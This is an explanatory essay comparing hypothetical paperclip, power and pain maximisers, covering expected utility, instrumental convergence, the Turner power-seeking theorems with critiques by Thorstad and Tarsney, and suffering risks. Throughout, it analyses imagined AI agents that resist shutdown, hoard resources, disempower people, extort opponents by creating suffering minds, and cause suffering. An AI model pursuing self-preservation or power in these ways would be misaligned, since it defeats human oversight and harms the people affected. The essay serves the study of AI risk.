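# Paperclip, power and pain maximisers, and whether a utility-maximising agent has intentions and values

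## What is a paperclip maximiser, and what does it maximise?

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary artificial intelligence that is very good at pursuing its only goal, which is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Since 2003, writers on the risks of advanced AI have used it to argue that a very capable machine might pursue something people find pointless, and might destroy them in the process without any hostility towards them. It is interesting because its design is so simple, with only three parts: a way of scoring possible futures, a set of beliefs about which actions lead to which futures, and a rule for picking the action with the best prospects. The paperclips could be replaced with something else without changing the rest of the design.

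The usual definition, from *Paperclip maximizer* by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an agent that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. More exactly, it scores a future by multiplying the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand paperclips that last a century are therefore worth ten times as much to it as ten thousand that rust away in a year. The agent can be an imperfect reasoner that overlooks good plans, but whenever it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it must prefer the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

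### Scores and gambles

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but decision theorists now mostly use it to mean strength of preference. The modern sense is the one that applies to the paperclip maximiser, because its definition doesn't require it to enjoy anything.

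A paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips themselves, not utility as a reward that paperclips bring. *Utility function*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that pursues chocolate ice cream. The agent is not trying to obtain some further thing called utility; the number only measures how strongly it pursues the ice cream. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a related case, in which a mother pushes her son out of the path of a truck. She is steering towards a future in which he is alive, and merely believing that he is alive would not achieve this. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser gains nothing by tampering with its own counter until the display reads a trillion, because its utility function scores the paperclips rather than the display.

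Most choices involve uncertainty, so the agent also needs a way to combine scores with probabilities. For each action, it takes every outcome the action might have, multiplies that outcome's utility by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*:

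EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action that makes this sum largest.

Suppose someone offers a paperclip maximiser a choice between 1,000 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of 10,000 and an 80% chance of none. If all the paperclips would last equally long, only the number matters. The sure thing has an expected utility of 1,000, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 2,000, so the maximiser takes the gamble, even though it will probably get nothing. It would take the gamble as long as the chance of winning was above 10%.

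Most people would prefer a certain $1,000,000 to an even chance of $2,000,010, as LessWrong points out, even though the gamble pays five dollars more on average. The second million adds less to their lives than the first. If the utilities of nothing, one million and two million are 0, 1 and 1.2, the certain million has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble 0.6, so expected-utility theory recommends the certain million. The theory therefore does not in itself require an agent to prefer long shots. The paperclip maximiser prefers them because Yudkowsky's definition makes its utility rise linearly with the number of paperclips, so the billionth paperclip counts for exactly as much as the first.

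The table below shows what four agents would make of the same offer, with *n* for the number of paperclips.

| What the agent scores | Sure thing | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000 | 2,000 | gamble |
| 2*n* + 500 | 2,500 | 4,500 | gamble |
| square root of *n* | about 31.6 | 20 | sure thing |
| −*n* | −1,000 | −2,000 | sure thing |

The agent that scores 2*n* + 500 is the paperclip maximiser in different units. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which action ranks highest, so decision theorists treat the results as the same utility function, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for temperature. The square-root agent also prefers more paperclips to fewer, but it makes a different choice because taking square roots changes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

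Multiplying the paperclip maximiser's utility function by minus one produces an agent that minimises the expected number of paperclips. It accepts the 1,000 paperclips only because the alternative is an expected 2,000. If a third option offered no paperclips at all, it would take that, while the square-root agent, which also chose the 1,000, would turn it down. Left to itself, the minimiser would presumably start melting down existing paperclips. It may be as capable as the paperclip maximiser, since the two designs differ only in the sign of the utility function.

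OpenAI researchers ran into a small version of this reversal while training a language model on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting from natural language. The resulting model still wrote readable text, but optimised it for negative sentiment, which the paper calls "maximally bad output". A 2019 language model was nothing like an agent that ranks whole futures of the universe, but the training optimised the wrong goal about as effectively as it would have optimised the right one.

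### Ends and means

A paperclip maximiser would want steel, electricity, money and a good knowledge of metallurgy, all for the sake of making paperclips, and it would probably spend little of its time bending wire. A final goal (many writers say "terminal goal") is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach something else.

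Yudkowsky's essay makes the distinction precise with the example of a sick sister. If she lives, the utility is 1, and if she dies, it is 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if her sibling gives her penicillin and 0.3 if not. Those numbers are also the expected utilities, so the sibling gives the penicillin. Penicillin is not in the utility function, and its value comes entirely from the probabilities. A sibling who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, without any change in what he or she finally wants. A paperclip maximiser values steel wire in the same way. If it came to believe that paperclips are easier to make from plastic, it would lose interest in steel. No such discovery could make it lose interest in paperclips, because on this design their value does not depend on any belief about what they lead to.

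Instrumental goals do not really exist in a model as simple as the penicillin case, because each action leads directly to an outcome. They appear when the agent has to plan through a chain of causes. If having money reliably leads to having paperclips, however the agent got the money, it can aim for money first and work out the purchase later. This shortcut saves a lot of calculation, but a competent planner drops it when it fails. Someone who wants to drive to the shops wants to get into the car, but would not rip off the door with a steam shovel to do so. A paperclip maximiser would place no value on money that could never help it buy or produce a paperclip.

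In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the claim that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. On this view, they will share them because some means are useful for almost any final goal.

### Where the example came from

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky described a class of hostile AIs to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. These AIs had no admirable quality except "pure computational intelligence", which they devoted entirely to making an infinite number of paperclips. He added that if this seems stupid to people, it is because they are judging it by the whole of human morality.

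Later that year, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He imagined one whose sole goal was something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom was warning readers not to assume that machines will have human motives. The warning also applied to fears of rebellion, since he found it equally plausible that a superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to revolt.

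Accounts differ on who first thought of the paperclip maximiser. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky and the mailing list, but earlier versions in the page's edit history credited first Bostrom's paper and later conversations between the two men. The mailing-list message is some months older than the published paper, but this doesn't settle who had the idea first, because academics usually finish a conference paper well before it appears and the two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for the paperclips.

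According to LessWrong, the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine, and because the goal has little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike winning wars or curing cancer. If the goal were winning wars, readers would blame the catastrophe on its violence, and if it were curing cancer, some would wonder how much harm a cure could justify. With paperclips, they have to look for the danger in the maximising. The machine in the story kills people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, much as road builders clear a forest. Yudkowsky says of the example that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, and "you are made of atoms it can use for something else."

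Goals that sound better than making paperclips can have the same problem. An optimiser with the goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by instantly vaporising every human being. One that took smiles as its measure of happiness might rearrange every human face, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. One with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn all available matter into computers. "Paperclip" has therefore become a general term. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, uses it for any arrangement of matter that would seem worthless even from a very broad-minded point of view. A comment on the entry adds that people who expect an AI to "become a paperclip maximiser" usually mean that its goal will differ enough from human preferences to leave a world as worthless to humans as one full of literal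 paperclips.

### Wrong instructions or a stray goal

In the popular version of the story, a factory owner gives the machine its goal. The owner asks for paperclips but leaves out everything that people take for granted, and the machine follows the instruction exactly. Bostrom's paper leans this way. He imagines well-meaning programmers who make a bad mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine then turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. His version has no factory owner, though, and a mistake in a goal system need not be a silly instruction. AI researchers call it an outer alignment failure when people specify the wrong goal.

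Yudkowsky says that he meant a different case, in which people aim at a sensible goal but the machine's internal processes settle on another, which nobody specified and which looks completely arbitrary from the outside. This is usually called an inner alignment failure. Tiny molecular shapes that look a little like paperclips might happen to satisfy that goal best. They would be tiny because, if each object of the right kind earns one point, the machine can get the highest score by making each object as small as it can be and still count. The LessWrong page was renamed "squiggle maximiser", after these molecular squiggles, to distinguish the idea from the factory story.

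It is harder to say whether this was the lesson from the start. An early version of the page's historical note presented it as fact, but a later edit changed the wording to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. The more cautious wording seems right, since he didn't explain in his 2003 remark about paperclips how the machines acquired their goal. Some critics also dislike the renaming. They argue that the paperclip maximiser most people have heard of is a story about instructions and should keep its name, whatever origins the two ideas share.

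The disagreement matters for preventing the disaster. If the problem is the instructions, people need to specify better what they want. If the problem is the training, even a flawless specification might not help, because the machine could come out of training with some other goal. The disagreement matters much less for predicting what the finished agent would do, because either problem can produce the same utility function, and an agent that maximises that function will act the same way regardless of its origin.

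### Scoring power, scoring pain

An expected-utility maximiser can have other final goals, and this report compares the paperclip maximiser with a "power maximiser" and a "pain maximiser", neither of which is an established term. A power maximiser is an expected-utility maximiser whose final goal is its own control over resources and future options. It would gather steel, money and computers much as the paperclip maximiser does, but it would have no further goal to use them for.

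A pain maximiser is an expected-utility maximiser whose final goal is to maximise the amount of suffering felt by minds. It needs minds to exist and suffer, whereas a paperclip maximiser could reach its goal in a universe with no living things.

The first question about these three agents is how much depends on their goals. This includes how differently they would behave and whether a highly intelligent machine could have any of these goals. It could if Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is true, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The second question is whether something with the design they share is an agent and, if so, whether it intends the deaths it causes or values the paperclips it makes. All three can be defined by a list of outcomes with scores, a table of probabilities and a rule for choosing the action with the highest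 expected score. Critics object that some utility function will fit any behaviour, even that of a falling stone.

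## How does wanting power for its own sake differ from wanting it as a means?

While gathering resources, a paperclip maximiser and a power maximiser would behave much alike, and both would resist anyone who tried to take the resources away. Their behaviour would differ once they could exchange power for something else. The paperclip maximiser would give up its power, and even its existence, if that produced enough paperclips, whereas the power maximiser would give up neither for paperclips.

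### Means that suit almost any end

Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence covers five goals for an agent: staying in existence, keeping its final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving its technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose final goal concerns the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death.

A paperclip maximiser that came to want staples would make fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks that for software this reason goes deeper than survival. A program can copy itself or move to another machine, and a paperclip maximiser loses nothing by ending if a copy with the same goal carries on. He allows for exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that it had done so, because they would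 otherwise refuse to deal with it. (Whether an agent that guards a goal also values it is a question for later.)

Better reasoning and more information usually help an agent choose well, but only up to a point. An agent with a reliable adviser may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

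An agent can make more by improving its technology or by acquiring more materials. Bostrom argues that a machine would have reason to keep acquiring resources even without the desire for status that drives much of people's pursuit of wealth. It could colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching a single spacecraft that copies itself. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences and computers for planning. Bostrom allows that an agent with less efficient technology may gain too little from expansion to justify it, and that a latecomer may find that competitors already hold everything within reach.

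An agent with a modest goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every one meets the specification, so it keeps checking. Suppose its utility is 1 if the 32 paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, it starts out 99% sure that they do, and each inspection removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. Its expected utility rises from 0.99 to 0.999 after one inspection and to 0.9999 after two. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent goes on acquiring equipment for further tests as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

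The example assumes that inspections don't reduce the agent's utility. If each one reduced it by 0.001, the agent would carry out the first, which gains 0.009, and skip the second, which gains 0.0009. Without such a reduction, an agent that doesn't value resources for their own sake would still acquire them indefinitely. Endless acquisition is therefore poor evidence that an agent wants power for its own sake.

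### A measure of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

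They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well an agent in a given state could do on average across many possible goals:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, R is a reward function, and D is a probability distribution over reward functions, representing the goals under consideration. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, meaning the largest total discounted reward an agent with goal R could expect to collect from s onwards. E_{R∼D} is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

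The other parts of the formula are corrections. It subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for its current state whatever it does next, so the reward doesn't measure its control over the future. The rewards from the next step onwards have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ turns their weighted sum into an average reward per step. Without that factor, the total would generally grow without limit as γ approached 1.

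Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot that has shut down for good stays in one state and gets an average reward of 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot that can choose which of two states to stay in gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. Each extra option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

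### What the theorem shows

Suppose a robot can either shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle in the workshop or the library. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the robot does better by staying on.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their result applies when the futures one action opens up include a relabelled copy of all those another action opens up. Any reward function's rewards can be rearranged among the states in many ways. Under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. They also prove that, for most rearrangements, agents that maximise their long-run average reward avoid ending up in any particular state they can never leave. Shutdown is often such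 a state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, staying alive lets the player reach thousands of endings that an early death rules out. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

The optimal action can still be one that leads to less POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to a position from which an agent can reach three resting places, and another leads to a position from which it can reach only two of those three. Under the uniform distribution, the POWER of these positions is 3/4 and 2/3 respectively. Yet the second path is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the first is a detour for an agent that prefers one of the two places both paths can reach. A paperclip maximiser has a definite goal, so it would give up an option that could never lead to more paperclips, whereas an agent whose final goal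 was POWER itself would take the detour.

Turner and colleagues' result covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. They say it does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They only conjecture that agents which care a lot about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Turner has since become more critical of applying the theorem to trained systems. He now considers it a mistake to treat the reward in training as the goal of the finished system. Rewards change a system's internal workings so that some behaviour becomes more likely, and the resulting system may not want reward or maximise it. He thinks the mathematics is more relevant to whatever goals a system has come to use in its internal planning.

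In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, because trained agents need not be even approximately so. They instead studied decision procedures that someone could redirect by changing a setting, such as the reward function. This extends the argument to a more realistic kind of machine. They also speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into advanced systems, and that most of these goals would favour seeking power.

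### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often confuse. One is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

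This objection has little force against the paperclip maximiser, which by definition has only one goal and nothing to weigh against it. If robbing a bank led to more paperclips in expectation, it would rob the bank. The objection matters for predicting real AI systems, which may have many goals or an aversion to certain acts.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier paper, makes a similar point about a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a utility function for each. If the agent is indifferent to a region and can use its resources to gain utility elsewhere, it will strip the region. If the agent cares about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most *c* to it, it will still strip the region for any gain larger than *c*. Thorstad finds this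 plausible but unsurprising. As an example, he says that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. For a paperclip maximiser, *c* is zero for any region without paperclips, even if people live there.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns the wrong kind of power. In their sense, an agent gains power whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals. It could use that position to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The theorem does not show that agents would want to take control away from people.

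His next objection replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states the agent can move around in freely but can never leave. Each state is a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that under most rearrangements the agent would go in. Engineers could then make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might realise that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown depends on that number.

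Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, not the other functions made by rearranging its values. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

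This seems right as a criticism of treating the theorem as a forecast. Counting rearrangements gives a probability only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, and designers are trying to make some far more likely than others. But his conclusion also depends on training working reasonably well, and many people who worry about power-seeking doubt that it will. This dispute matters little for the paperclip maximiser, because we know its goal and can explain why it would avoid shutdown without counting rearrangements.

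### Choices that power cannot rank

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker version of the claim. He considers expected-utility maximisers whose utility functions come from a random process that favours no outcome over any other. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and he treats an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

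Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers, and some more. A random agent is then more likely to choose A than B, because it can never do worse at A and may do better. If A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose A and would accept some small risk to get there. This supports several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never narrows an agent's range, since the agent can always ignore it.

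Real choices are rarely so clear, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, or by anything else, could always identify the one that random agents are more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

- In the "veto" position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
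- In the "boost" position, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1, to the boost, which gives it 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2, to the veto, which gives it 1/3. So nobody can predict which kind of power an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

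The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that much power doesn't need to choose between vetoes and boosts. Most expected-utility maximisers would be tempted by it, unless they were already doing very well or had to give up a lot to try for it. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of fairly little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world of many strong competitors, like the present human one. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser without serious rivals is close to the case where the idea is most useful.

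### Eight units and an offer

Suppose an agent starts with one unit of a resource. The resource doubles in each of three periods, and the agent can turn any unit into 100 paperclips. A paperclip maximiser's score is the number of paperclips it makes (ignoring that the early ones exist slightly longer), while a power maximiser is scored on how many units it controls at the end.

Both agents start by saving their units. The paperclip maximiser could spend its one unit on 100 paperclips at the start, but by waiting it gets 2 units, then 4, then 8. After the third period, it spends all 8 to make 800 paperclips, while the power maximiser keeps its 8. Until then, nobody could have told the two agents apart by looking at what they held.

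Now suppose a rival with better machinery offers, at the start, to make 900 paperclips if the agent hands over its unit and shuts down for good. The paperclip maximiser accepts, because 900 is more than 800. The power maximiser refuses, because it would end up with no units instead of 8. The table shows how they would respond to this and some other offers.

| Offer at the start | Paperclip maximiser | Power maximiser |
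|---|---|---|
| 900 paperclips for its unit and permanent shutdown | accepts | refuses |
| 9 million paperclips on the same terms | accepts | refuses |
| 7 units at the end, plus 200 paperclips from the rival | accepts (900 paperclips) | refuses (7 units) |
| 10 units at the end, after switching off for three periods | accepts (1,000 paperclips) | accepts (10 units) |
| an even chance of 17 units at the end or destruction | accepts (850 expected) | accepts (8.5 expected) |

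The power maximiser will accept a temporary shutdown or a serious risk of destruction if it expects to control more as a result. It refuses permanent shutdown, however many paperclips it is offered, because it would then control nothing. The paperclip maximiser will accept permanent shutdown if it expects this to lead to more paperclips. It would therefore choose the rival's offer over 800 paperclips only if it thought the chance of the rival keeping its word was above 8/9. If its makers wanted to switch it off and make no paperclips, it would resist them as firmly as the power maximiser would.

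The two agents also respond differently to danger. Suppose thieves have a chance *q* of taking everything in each period. Waiting one more period multiplies the expected number of units by 2(1 − *q*), so the paperclip maximiser waits only while *q* is below one half. If *q* is 60%, each unit it keeps becomes 0.8 units on average by the next period, so it makes its paperclips now. The power maximiser would keep its units even if *q* were 99%, because it prefers a 1% chance of still having them to the certainty of having none.

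A paperclip maximiser needs some deadline, or it will never make any paperclips. If the doubling went on forever, it would always do better to wait one more period, so it would behave just like the power maximiser. In Bostrom's picture of colonising space, the expansion of the universe sets a deadline by eventually putting all remaining resources out of reach. After that, the paperclip maximiser has little reason to keep steel that it could turn into paperclips.

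Much of the difference between these agents is that a power maximiser wants control for itself, while a paperclip maximiser doesn't care who makes the paperclips. Two paperclip maximisers with the same beliefs could therefore pool everything they have, and one could shut down to save electricity. Two power maximisers have different goals even if their designs are identical, because each wants a different agent to be in control. Whether copying itself would serve a power maximiser's goal depends on whether its designers counted a copy's resources as its own.

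A power maximiser doesn't have to destroy every rival. It could tolerate others who obeyed it or were too weak to interfere. Tarsney points out that power isn't always something people take from each other. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone suggests, they all have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

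It also matters whether the agent scores the amount it controls or its share of the total. Suppose the agent and a rival each control 8 units, and the agent can give up 2 of its own to destroy 6 of the rival's. An agent that scores the amount refuses, because it would fall from 8 units to 6, but one that scores its share accepts, because its share would rise from a half to three-quarters. Agents that score amounts can gain from trade with each other, whereas two agents that score shares of the same total can only gain at each other's expense.

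People might also fare differently under the two goals. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A power maximiser that counted influence over other minds would have some reason to keep people alive, but no reason to leave them free. A paperclip maximiser would keep them alive only while they were useful for making paperclips.

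### Power to do what?

Power is normally the power to do something, so it is not obvious that anyone could want it as a final goal. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as his present means to obtain "some future apparent good". If that good is itself power, the definition becomes circular. The agent wants the means to get more means, and nothing determines what counts as a means.

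Hobbes also thought that people have a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only in death. His explanation treats power purely as a means. He thought people can't be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have without acquiring more. Similarly, the agent with 32 paperclips has all it wants but keeps acquiring resources because it can't be certain that it does.

The formula of Turner and colleagues suggests one way to avoid the circularity. It defines power by an average over many possible goals, so the agent's actual goal doesn't appear in the definition. An agent that maximised POWER would try to be in the position that would suit it best if it didn't yet know what it wanted. Its designers would still have to choose the distribution of goals, D, and their choice can change which states have the most POWER. If D contains only a reward function that rewards only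 shutdown, then shutdown has the most POWER, as Turner and colleagues note, so an agent maximising POWER would switch itself off.

Even the uniform distribution gives strange results. If Dreamland had a thousand states and the agent could stay in whichever it liked, its POWER there would be 1000/1001, close to the maximum of 1. An agent maximising POWER might therefore choose Dreamland over a smaller real world and stay there forever. Few people would call that power, presumably because the options in Dreamland make no difference to anything outside it. A better measure would have to give more weight to options that matter, and the designers would have to decide which ones do.

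A utility function has to score every outcome, so a power maximiser needs a complete ranking of positions, including the veto and the boost. Tarsney's result implies that no such ranking can always match what agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. The designers would therefore have to decide which kind of control counts as more power, and the agent would pursue power as they defined it, sometimes when most other agents would choose differently.

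They could avoid much of this by listing concrete things, such as joules of energy or units of computing. The power maximiser in the example above has a clear goal because it counts units. It resembles a paperclip maximiser, except that its units are useful for other purposes and only those under its own control count.

People sometimes want useful things and never use them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money for itself, and their desire to have it is often stronger than their desire to use it. Mill explained that, by association, people come to see what they first wanted as a means to happiness as a part of happiness. He thought the same happens with power and fame, though these also bring some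 immediate pleasure.

Mill's example of the miser is a good answer to the claim that nobody can want a means as an end, though Mill was not replying to Hobbes. The example doesn't show how to measure power, which has no natural unit as money does. Mill's explanation, that people come to want money for itself by associating it with what it buys, also depends on human psychology, which an expected-utility maximiser need not share. Designers could build a power maximiser without any such association, once they had decided how to measure power.

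## What changes when the goal is pain?

A paperclip maximiser would see people as raw material, obstacles or temporary workers. Pain exists only in minds, so a pain maximiser would see people as a small existing source of what it wants. It therefore has a reason to keep them alive and conscious, and to create many more minds that suffer.

A pain maximiser would not necessarily keep human beings alive. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses the researcher Carl Shulman's idea that civilisations might build computing matter that produces as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the energy that supports one person could run a thousand artificial minds, each suffering as much as the person could, a pain maximiser would take people apart for materials, as a paperclip maximiser would, and make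 the artificial minds suffer instead.

Many people believe that some lives are worse than death. In a survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most severely ill hospital patients considered incontinence, depending on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed worse than death. On a simple scale, a mostly happy life counts as +1, never existing as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. A future with paperclips and no people then scores 0, and a future with 10²⁰ mostly unhappy lives scores −10²⁰. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

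### Indifference and hostility

A paperclip maximiser gives the same score to two futures with the same number of paperclips, even if people live well in the first and are in agony in the second. It is therefore indifferent to human welfare. A pain maximiser gives the second future a higher score, and in that sense it is hostile.

This kind of hostility lies in the scoring rule, so anyone who could read the rule could check for it. It requires no anger, hatred or enjoyment, and a pain maximiser might feel nothing, unlike a human sadist, who takes pleasure in cruelty. A machine with some equivalent of rage would still be indifferent to people if it ranked futures only by how many paperclips they contain. A pain maximiser also wouldn't oppose everything people want. It would leave them any pleasures that didn't relieve pain or use up something it needed.

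The two agents differ most clearly in what they would accept in exchange for sparing people pain. If a paperclip maximiser could run a factory in two equally productive ways, one painful for the workers and one painless, it would choose the painless one for a single extra paperclip. A pain maximiser would spare those workers only if that caused more suffering elsewhere. People could try to bargain with a paperclip maximiser by offering it steel, but a pain maximiser would use anything they gave it to cause pain.

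A pain maximiser might not show its hostility for a long time. Like the agents in the earlier example, whose resources doubled in each period, it can usually cause more pain by building up resources first and using them later. It might treat people well for decades if their cooperation helped it to acquire more resources.

The opposite of a pain maximiser is a pleasure maximiser, an expected-utility maximiser whose final goal is the amount of pleasure felt by minds. Like a pain maximiser, it needs minds and might replace people with something that feels more per unit of energy, so humans could die out under a goal that many of them would find attractive.

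### Suffering as a by-product or a means

An agent can cause enormous suffering without having it as a final goal. Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence might do this, and a paperclip maximiser could cause suffering in two of these ways.

A paperclip maximiser could cause suffering through what Sotala and Gloor call "suffering subroutines". It would need workers, such as robots or programs that each handle part of the job. Pain evolved to guide the behaviour of many animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. If workers that feel pain took the fewest resources to build, the maximiser would build them, and they might feel little pleasure to make up for it. Sotala and Gloor cite a psychological theory on which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up skills and resources.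 A central planner that supplied its workers with everything they needed might have no use for positive emotions.

The other route is "mind crime", Bostrom's term for mistreating minds inside a computer. A paperclip maximiser might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study how they respond to various situations and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate its chances of meeting aliens, and so repeat hundreds of millions of years of wild animal suffering.

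The workers' suffering is a means, because the pain itself keeps them on task. In the simulated evolution, suffering is a by-product, since the agent wants the information and would learn as much if the animals felt nothing. This difference matters for whether the agent intends the suffering. Extortion is a clearer case of suffering as a means. A paperclip maximiser in conflict with an opponent that hates suffering could create suffering minds, or threaten to, until the opponent gave way. A pain maximiser would be worse at extortion, because its victims would have little reason to think that giving way would stop the suffering.

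The two agents would cause very different amounts of suffering. A paperclip maximiser would build as few workers as it needed, since the matter in them could have been paperclips. It would switch to painless workers if they took slightly fewer resources, and presumably dismantle them all at the end. A pain maximiser would use everything it had to make suffering as widespread and intense as possible.

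A paperclip maximiser could still cause a vast amount of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If a paperclip maximiser used a billionth of that capacity for workers that suffer, it would have 10¹⁶ of them, over a million times the number of people alive today. A pain maximiser with the same star could create a billion times as many suffering minds. Sotala and Gloor define a "suffering risk" as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, and either agent could cause suffering on that scale.

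### Malice and reversed signs

Someone might build a pain maximiser on purpose. Sotala and Gloor point out that many societies have treated public cruelty as entertainment, and that some people, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have carried out organised torture. But cruel people generally want particular victims to suffer. A pain maximiser would count its makers' pain along with everyone else's, so a sadist with any concern for himself would have good reason not to build one.

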